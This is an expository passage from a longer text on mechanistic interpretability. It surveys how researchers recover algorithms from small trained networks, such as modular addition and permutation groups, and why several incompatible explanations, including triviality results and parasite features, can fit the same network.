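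The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, 205 of them on an average token. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method up to four times as many parts, the number it used hardly changed, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features. Some parts also spanned several attention heads. For instance, the tendency to attend to recent tokens came largely from one pair of parts that worked across heads, so studying each head separately would have split that operation up.

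When only the needed parts were kept, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was fairly robust to brief searches for damaging combinations, but longer searches found combinations that made the output almost unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an intensive search can exploit random noise even in a correct decomposition. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

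They also used the parts to trace and change behaviour. After "< u, v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 55%, and removing two of the parts involved reduced the probability to 5%. In another experiment, they rewrote one part by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and they had picked the task because it looked easy.

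The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues drew from these parts are still attribution graphs. They show how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graphs alone. For the ear and muzzle neurons at the start of this section, such a graph could show that both contributed to the later neuron on a given photograph, but it would not contain the rule ReLU(2a + 2b − 3). Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how the parts combine inside neurons, and their early results suggest that they may do so in simpler ways than they could have.

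## How well do the methods work on small networks and networks with a known algorithm?

Researchers have come closest to recovering a complete rule in networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that starts again from 0 at a fixed number p. With p = 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2, the remainder after dividing 7 by 5. This is a classification task because the network takes a pair of whole numbers (a, b) from 0 to p − 1 and picks one of p labels.

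Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The late improvement suggested that the network had replaced memorised answers with a general method, which Nanda and colleagues then tried to read from the weights.

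### Addition as rotation

They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Let k be a whole number, the frequency, and let w stand for 2πk/p. The steps are:

1. The first weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
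3. The last weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

This score is 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the correct answer scores highest. For p = 5 and k = 1, the numbers lie on a circle, 72 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. These add up to 504 degrees, a full turn plus 144, which is the position of 2.

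| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 + 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates some answers. At k = 14, an answer 8 above the correct one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 and the angle is therefore 112/113 of a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores, so a wrong answer that scored high at one frequency scored low at another.

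The evidence for this account was unusually good. The last weights matched sines and cosines at the five frequencies with an error below 0.55%. In the directions those weights read, the sine and cosine of w(a + b) explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The loss should have risen if the explanation had left out an important part of the method. What was removed was probably a remnant of the memorised answers.

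The account also helped explain the training. When Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies, performance began to improve thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs did. The network had built its method gradually, and the sudden jump in accuracy came when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

These tests give more evidence about what step 2 produces than about how the network produces it. A feed-forward layer adds its inputs and applies ReLU, and has no operation for multiplying two cosines. Later disputes have mostly been about this step.

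### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and described an alternative, the pizza. Instead of adding the angles, a pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. With p = 5 and k = 1, three pairs add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
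|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 72° | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3, 4 | 252° | 0.81 |

The directions 72° and 252° are opposite ends of one line. To treat them alike, the network needs an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can supply because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The pizza's score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The correct answer therefore scores 0.81 for the pair (3, 4) but only 0.31 for (0, 2). If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is unreliable. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One of them was right on 32.8% of pairs when Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, and on 91.4% when they kept three.

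Zhong and colleagues used p = 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they held constant. In the network with constant attention, the correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, because the two formulas differ by only one factor. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed a reasonable fit. Nanda and colleagues' network looks like a clock by this standard, because the clock formula explained 95% of the variance in its scores and would explain only about 80% in a pure pizza network.

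Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks with little attention mostly resembled the pizza algorithm, those with a lot mostly resembled the clock algorithm, and some in between may have used a mixture. But both descriptions apply only to networks that place the numbers on circles. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, 34% did this. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later work. Among networks with two to four layers, only 6–12% used circles.

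Two papers from 2025 argue that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm after all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In a network with p = 59, a neuron with frequency 15 responds similarly to numbers about 4 apart, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in all the sets.

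Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not occur naturally in these networks. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron's total, before ReLU, is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), a wave in a plus a wave in b. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the totals depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which gives the same information as the pizza's midpoint. In hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were usually close to equal, with or without ordinary attention. The paper also examines the networks that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a typical clock and a typical pizza. In each, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the totals of a group of neurons, as expected for a pizza.

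However, their own statistics show that the two designs differ. The positions of the neurons' strongest activations showed a small but statistically significant difference. The designs differed much more on one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, which compares how the score responds to small changes in each input. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also had an extra term that depends directly on a + b, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication that the clock requires. Both designs put the two numbers on circles, combine them and read off the angle of the sum. But a description of how networks combine the numbers has to allow for a range of mixtures, and a strict clock, in which attention does all the multiplication, seems to be rare or absent.

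Modular multiplication shows how the choice of coordinates can hide an algorithm. Networks learn this task too, but they seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that researchers had used a Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo 5, the nonzero numbers are powers of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 2⁵. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ = 2¹ = 2. When researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and carried out a clock-like addition.

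### Two explanations of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements in a way that can always be reversed. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. In this case, a network receives two shuffles and has to pick the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm for all finite groups. The network maps each element to a matrix so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices (such a mapping is called a representation). To score c as the answer for a and b, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix, and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace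 is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

In a network with one hidden layer trained on shuffles, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. They also made up almost all of the first and last weights, and keeping only their contribution to the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues reported that they could also extract the product matrices from the hidden activations.

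In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up exactly but concluded instead that most neurons track which coset a shuffle belongs to. One coset, for example, is the set of all shuffles that move the fifth card to the same place.

Suppose a neuron checks whether the fifth card ends up first. The first shuffle moves that card to place i, and the second moves whatever card is in place j to first place. The fifth card ends up first only if i = j. The neuron adds one number for i and another for j:

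| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if i is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If i and j are both 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If i is 2 and j is 4, the total is −2 − 2 = −4, which ReLU also turns into 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed has a total of 4 in that case, so both neurons are inactive only when the card ends up first. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify the resulting shuffle.

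Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence also fits this account. Stander and colleagues proved that the number of cosets the correct answer shares with c can rise and fall with the trace, so the scores would correlate with traces even if the network never multiplied matrices. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the simplest representation, a single number (+1 or −1) that records whether a shuffle is even or odd.

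They also tested predictions specific to cosets on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both shuffles' contributions should do no harm, because totals of zero stay at zero. Accuracy did stay at 100%, but it fell to 0% when they reversed only one contribution. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that one neuron could compute what had taken two, kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm gives no reason to expect this improvement. The coset account of the steps is therefore better supported, although both accounts were right that a few representations dominate the weights.

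### Explanations tested by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to combine the two accounts. They described networks that use a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For shuffles, the set could be five arrows, one per card, and the matrix for a shuffle would rearrange the arrows the same way the shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron that tracks where one arrow goes therefore uses both a representation and a coset.

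They tested this explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the networks. You can prove a network's accuracy without understanding how it works by running it on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A compact proof needs less computation because it uses the structure that an explanation describes to cover many pairs at once. But it must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so if the explanation misses something important, the guaranteed accuracy will be much lower than the real accuracy.

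With their unified account, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to run the network on every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Guaranteeing accuracy is a stricter test than replacing a few activations and checking the average loss, because the guarantee covers every input. The unified account is still incomplete, because it failed to give that guarantee for more than half of the networks.

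In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the group's multiplication table to calculate, before training, which directions a network's first weights would need. For shuffles of five cards, this left two possible sets of 16 dimensions, out of 120. Ordinary networks ended training with a median of 90.5% of their first weights, measured by squared size, in one of these sets. When Jeong and colleagues confined a network to the right directions from the start, it generalised after 150 steps instead of 64,050.

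They also predicted the highest accuracy a network could reach without those directions. A network that receives only whether each shuffle is even or odd can work out whether the result is even or odd, but 60 possible results are even and 60 are odd. Its accuracy over all pairs therefore cannot exceed 1/60, and no network they trained exceeded that limit. These predictions about what the networks represent are impressive, but they don't settle the dispute about which operations the networks perform. An algorithm based on cosets and one based on matrices can use the same directions, so the result fits both accounts.

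### Programs compiled into weights

In all these cases, the investigators had to infer the true algorithm. *Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a compiler that avoids this problem by turning short programs, such as one that sorts a list, into transformer weights. Investigators can then check a method's answer against the program. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, with each variable stored separately and most weights equal to zero, so a method that works on a compiled network may fail on a trained one.

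*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic test cases. Its networks learn by gradient descent, with a penalty when swapping internal values doesn't have the effect it would have in a chosen algorithm. The training also penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more natural, but the separation between the circuit and the rest of the network is still artificial.

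Researchers have also compared circuit-finding methods on ordinary language models, usually by checking the results against an earlier human analysis. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. For a task in which GPT-2 Small had to produce a later year than the one given, their program selected 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that automation can save work, but the program and the earlier researchers could have missed the same parts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, also tests whether methods can locate a given variable. Distributed alignment search, which searches for a variable specified in advance, did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

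Finding the right connections is easier than finding the rule they carry out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tested whether one can at least detect that two networks use different algorithms without knowing what the algorithms are. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two counted to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva turned each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, using the *InterpBench* technique to preserve the algorithm.

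The method measures how well a linear map can translate one network's activations into another's. The score is close to 1 if a network's activations match those of its own variants no better than those of the other network, and 0 if they always match its own variants better. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Comparisons between different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. The method could therefore separate algorithms that gave almost the same outputs, though every variant in this test came from a known program. It also does not identify the algorithm, so someone still has to interpret at least one of the networks.

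### Reading a detector from the signs of its weights

Knowing a trained network's task can make its algorithm easier to check, but isn't enough to identify the algorithm. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical rules and interpreted the networks mainly from the signs of their weights. In one experiment, a network with 128 hidden neurons and one output had to decide whether a sequence of 128 zeros and ones contained four ones in a row. Every positive example and nearly every negative example had six ones within a stretch of eight positions, so counting the ones would not have worked.

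The full grid of weights looked disordered. Adler and colleagues separated the neurons that raised the output from those that lowered it. Most of the neurons that raised it had blocks of four consecutive positive weights, separated by negative weights. They also had negative biases, which made each block act roughly like ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), a neuron that is active only if all four inputs are 1. On average, about 13 neurons responded to each possible position of the four ones. Each neuron covered several positions, but two positions shared only about two neurons on average, so the combination of active neurons could identify the position.

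To test this reading, Adler and colleagues wrote a program that used only those combinations. Over 50 training runs, it correctly determined whether there were four ones in a row more than 92% of the time. It found the exact set of starting positions 82.6% of the time, although the network was never trained to report positions. The network's error rates were 0.7% on negative examples and 1.7% on positive ones, compared with 6.8% and 7.7% for the program. Much of the difference may come from the neurons that lower the output, which the program ignored. These neurons had alternating positive and negative weights and seemed to detect gaps between ones.

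The program also started with a hint, because Adler and colleagues already knew to look for blocks of four. They had no such hint in another experiment, where the output was "yes" if both inputs in any of several randomly chosen pairs were 1. They recovered nearly all the pairs by finding the inputs whose weights had the most similar sizes, but only if the network had enough training data to learn the rule well.

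A third experiment showed why a task's description can be misleading about the algorithm. The network had to output "yes" if every pair contained at least one 1. Its hidden neurons detected pairs with two zeros, and any such pair pushed the output towards "no". Adler and colleagues had expected the hidden layer to check each pair for a 1 and the output layer to combine the results. The two rules are logically equivalent, so the outputs alone would not have shown that this expectation was wrong.

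This method works on a first hidden layer because the investigator knows what each input means. In the next layer, each input is a neuron that may take part in many features, so the investigator has to work out those features first. Adler and colleagues propose doing this one layer at a time, but they describe the step past a nonlinear layer as unsolved.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Eric Jonas and Konrad Körding tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that people understood completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip that ran early video games. Engineers know its wiring, its instruction set and the purpose of its parts. The study treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

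Jonas and Körding disabled one transistor at a time in a processor and found some that only one game needed. A neuroscientist using this method might conclude that some transistors were specialized for the game Donkey Kong. But the transistors performed basic steps such as adding binary digits, which happened to matter in one game and not in the others during the test. Jonas and Körding also looked for transistors that switched with the brightness of a pixel, and searched for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. These methods found plenty of structure, but didn't lead them to the registers, adders and instructions that explain how a processor works.

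Interpretability researchers have a few advantages over this imagined neuroscientist. They can design inputs that differ in one relevant respect and swap particular values between runs. Jonas and Körding's tests didn't allow such carefully chosen contrasts, and they used complete games, which is like testing which neurons a language model needs to write an essay. Still, disabling a transistor is much like ablating a neuron. In both cases, a part's importance to one task is weak evidence that its job is specific to that task, even when the recording of the system is complete.

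### From small networks to large classifiers

The successes with small networks depended on advantages that large classifiers lack. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 possible inputs, but nobody can run a classifier on every possible photograph of a dog. A compact proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which does not exist for a label like "Pomeranian". Stander and colleagues had complete data, a small network and more than a century of group theory to guide them, and still found the work difficult. The theory was particularly useful for choosing which coordinates to try. A dog classifier might have equally simple features, but in coordinates that no theory suggests.

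Some of the findings extend a little further. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that received pictures of numbers and generated a picture of their sum. This is harder than working with pairs of labels, but the task was still modular addition, which has the same mathematical structure whatever the numbers look like.

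For an ordinary image classifier, the closest equivalent is probably the handmade version of InceptionV1's curve detectors. That test didn't need a complete list of inputs or a formula for the task, but it covered only one family of neurons in the early layers, where edges and angles are natural features to look for.

The algorithm found in a small network can also differ from the one a large network uses on a similar task. A clock network would count forward through the months by rotation, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition.

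## Can incompatible algorithms fit the same network?

A network can have several correct explanations that don't conflict. For example, Geiger and colleagues' handwritten network for the matching task checks whether two pairs of inputs both match or both differ. One explanation is that the network checks each pair and compares the results. A longer explanation keeps this description and adds how individual neurons carry out each check.

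A rival explanation is that the network compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the results match. This algorithm has as many steps as the real one and also gives the right answer on all 16 input combinations, because both algorithms output "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even. But the two explanations imply that the network computes different intermediate results.

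In this network, the activations rule out the rival algorithm, which compares the first input with the third. Those inputs are equal in 0, 0, 0, 0 but not in 1, 1, 0, 0, yet the first hidden layer has the same activations for both sequences. Neither this layer nor any later one can therefore store the result of the comparison. Rival algorithms can be much harder to rule out in trained networks.

### Every explanation of a small network

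*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks so small that researchers can list the possible explanations. It calls two explanations incompatible if both simplify the same behaviour in the same way but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute exclusive-or.

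They first ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading must specify which activations stand for 0 and which stand for 1, and the gates must be consistent from one layer to the next. The circuits averaged 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

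One circuit in a smaller network can be interpreted in two ways. The network has three hidden neurons, and its output is 0.5 + 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 1.5h₃.

| Input | h₁ = ReLU(x1 + x2) | h₂ = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | h₃ = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings of the network fit all four inputs. In the first, every activation above 0.5 counts as 1, so h₁ is an OR gate and h₃ is an AND gate, and the network outputs 1 when OR is true and AND is false. In the second, h₁ counts as 1 only above 1.5, which makes it another AND gate, and the network outputs 1 unless h₂ detects two zeros or h₃ detects two ones.

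An intervention can distinguish the two readings. If we copy h₁ = 2 from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 0, the output changes from 0 to 1. The OR reading predicts this change, but the other reading predicts the output stays at 0, because h₂ still detects two zeros.

Méloux and colleagues also used interventions like this in their other search, which started from algorithms instead of circuits. They found 56 ways to build exclusive-or from AND, OR and NOT that were shallow enough to fit into the network. They tested two of these, trying every group of neurons as the location for each intermediate gate. They kept only the maps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, meaning that the network's output matched the algorithm's after every swap of internal values. There were 159 such maps, with at least one for each algorithm, so the interventions reduced the number of explanations but did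 not leave only one.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. The circuit figures are undercounts because the circuit search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

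When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates from the same two inputs, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four. Beyond four gates, they found no significant change. A network trained on more tasks may have fewer unused components to support alternative explanations, which would be encouraging for interpreting large classifiers.

However, Méloux and colleagues still found many valid circuits in part of a larger network, which was trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons, and one output. They could search only from the first three-neuron layer onwards, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these can continue a valid circuit in the earlier part, so the complete network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the earlier part contains one, and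 none otherwise.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, and two copies of an algorithm in different neurons count as incompatible even if the network uses both. Such a count could list GPT-2 Small's name movers and their backups as competing explanations when they belong in one. The digit test also counted only circuits, and did not show that they carry out different algorithms. The result for the two exclusive-or algorithms is harder to dismiss, because the algorithms have different intermediate steps and both passed every test.

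### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about alignment maps. Their maps replace each layer's activations with an equally long list of new coordinates, and must be reversible, so that an investigator can swap a coordinate and translate the result back into activations. If the maps can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

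- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of digital images and text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

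The proof builds a map that contains the algorithm's answers. Suppose a trained network for the matching task gives different activations for all 16 inputs. We number each input by reading it as binary, so 1, 0, 1, 1 is input 11. The map turns the activations for input 11 into the coordinates (11, 11, 11), one each for B1, B2 and a spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up whether its first or second pair matches.

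Swapping B1 from input 1 into a run on input 11 changes the coordinates to (1, 11, 11). No input produces these coordinates, so the map's designer can choose which activations they translate back into. The first pair of input 1 and the second pair of input 11 both match, so the algorithm outputs "yes". The designer therefore picks unused activations from which the network also outputs "yes". Each output has infinitely many suitable activations, enough for every possible swap.

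The same trick works for the rival algorithm that compares the first input with the third. The designer only has to look up different answers. So even perfect interchange-intervention accuracy gives us almost no information about how the network performs the task.

This proof shows that a map exists, but finding one might be impractical, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. In a version of the matching task that compared short lists of numbers, they reached over 80% accuracy on a classifier with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. For the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, they used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm's one variable recorded the order in which the names were repeated. The maps matched the algorithm perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size.

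The random networks could not do these tasks, so they did not meet the theorem's last assumption. The maps must have learned the tasks themselves, using the activations as a record of the input. But accuracy stayed near 50% when the maps had to match an algorithm that stored a copy of the first item before comparing anything. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the activations contained this information, and suspected that their maps were too small to extract it.

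How complicated a map has to be may still be informative. The largest Pythia model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start of training onward. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. Training seems to have put the relevant information into a form that simpler maps could use. Sutter and colleagues saw this as intuitive support for linear representation but said they could not justify the intuition formally.

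### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition* describes a proof from Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system exposed to its surroundings implements every finite-state machine. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

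The basic argument requires only that we can choose which machine state each physical state stands for. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, p1 to p4, while a machine alternates between states A and B. If p1 and p3 stand for A, and p2 and p4 stand for B, the rock's history matches the machine's. Since a rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, we can match its history to any sequence of machine states of the same length.

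Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better theory of implementation. A machine also has states it would have entered if its input had been different, and the rock's history doesn't cover those. Chalmers required each component of the machine's state to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts. In Chalmers's view, this makes implementing a particular machine a very demanding condition. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the sequence of states a machine goes through while running a program.

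Interchange interventions seem to provide what Chalmers asked for, because they test what would happen if an internal value were different. But Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because every algorithm fits the networks even under these causal tests. In the earlier debate, Shagrir anticipated the less extreme problem that Méloux and colleagues found. He argues that even under stricter theories, a system may implement several complex machines at once.

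*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who responded to the philosophical problem by adding constraints on what counts as implementation. Interpretability researchers have mostly done the same, but each constraint depends on an assumption about networks or about what explanations are for.

### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious constraint is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the construction in the theorem. This assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. If a network stores one along a curve, a linear map may miss it, and the investigator may reject the correct algorithm.

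Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an absurd rule: "use a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman". A hypothetical language model has a value g for gender, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. Another value, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both nouns are singular, so n is −1 for both.

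A linear map can describe gender g and number n by the coordinates g and n − g. For "man", the coordinates are −1 and 0. Swapping in the gender coordinate from "woman" gives 1 and 0, which translate back into g = 1 and n = 1. The verb becomes plural, as if gender controlled it. The swap changed n only because the map's second coordinate depends on both g and n.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever one direction in the activations separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations, a more restricted kind of map, under stricter conditions. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they found a map that made the absurd grammatical rule appear to work. This problem is related to Makelov and colleagues' interpretability illusion,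 but here the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary use.

Nobody would seriously propose that grammatical rule, but the other example is more plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units column. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the "no carry" value from another sum should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but maps that could also stretch and skew two dimensions found one. This result might have suggested that the model carries digits much as people do.

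Further tests suggested otherwise. Removing the two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although backups elsewhere in the model might have compensated. Similar maps could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which would make no sense in ordinary addition. When the researchers studied real subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb, whereas in the parasitic cases the two directions were perpendicular. Checking for this difference may help detect parasites, but the researchers don't claim that unrelated directions must be perpendicular.

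### Choosing the simplest or most complete explanation

Another response is to choose the simplest explanation that passes the tests. This assumes that training tends to produce simple algorithms and that investigators can agree on how to measure simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor the number of parts singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why an investigator should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one extra node.

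Any measure of simplicity has to cover the map as well as the algorithm, since the map can contain most of the computation. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy should justify a more complicated map. Researchers faced the same problem with decoders that read information from activations. They proposed several ways to penalise complicated decoders but never agreed on one.

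A network trained on a harder task may have fewer possible explanations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers two networks whose adjacent layers match up to a linear map. It proves that if the task is hard enough and the networks make enough use of their nonlinear functions, their individual neurons must also match, apart from order and scale. This is consistent with the decline that Méloux and colleagues saw as they added tasks. But two networks that match neuron by neuron may each have several explanations, so the theorem doesn't show that either has only one.

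Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, based on the original theory of causal abstraction. An explanation should account for every state of the network, and investigators should give a causal reason for anything they leave out. An explanation of a network with backups would then have to include the backups, and several explanations that seem to compete would become parts of one. The standard would also rule out the construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which keeps a record of the input in coordinates that the algorithm doesn't use, though perhaps not every similar construction.

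This standard assumes that a complete explanation can also be useful. A trace of the forward pass is complete but not useful, and any shorter explanation leaves something out, so investigators would still need to decide which omissions are harmless.

### Judging explanations by prediction and control

Perhaps a unique explanation isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation is good if people can use it to predict or control the network, so two different explanations can both be good. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds in the dispute over interpretability illusions.

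This response depends on which predictions matter. Geiger and colleagues discuss a program that solves the matching task by checking the first pair and separately working out the final answer in one step. It never checks the second pair on its own. But if we define B2 as 1 whenever the result for the first pair equals the final answer, B2 always correctly records whether the second pair matches. An investigator can control the program through B1 and B2, but only by rewriting some of the program's rules during the intervention.

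Geiger and colleagues accept that this program implements the two-check algorithm in a minimal sense, but they think a good explanation should also help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose the second pair has so far been faces, and we replace them with arrows. A system that checks the second pair separately might only need to recognise the arrows to solve the new version. We would have less reason to expect this of a system that learned the final answer in one step. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables located with linear maps to help predict how models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task.

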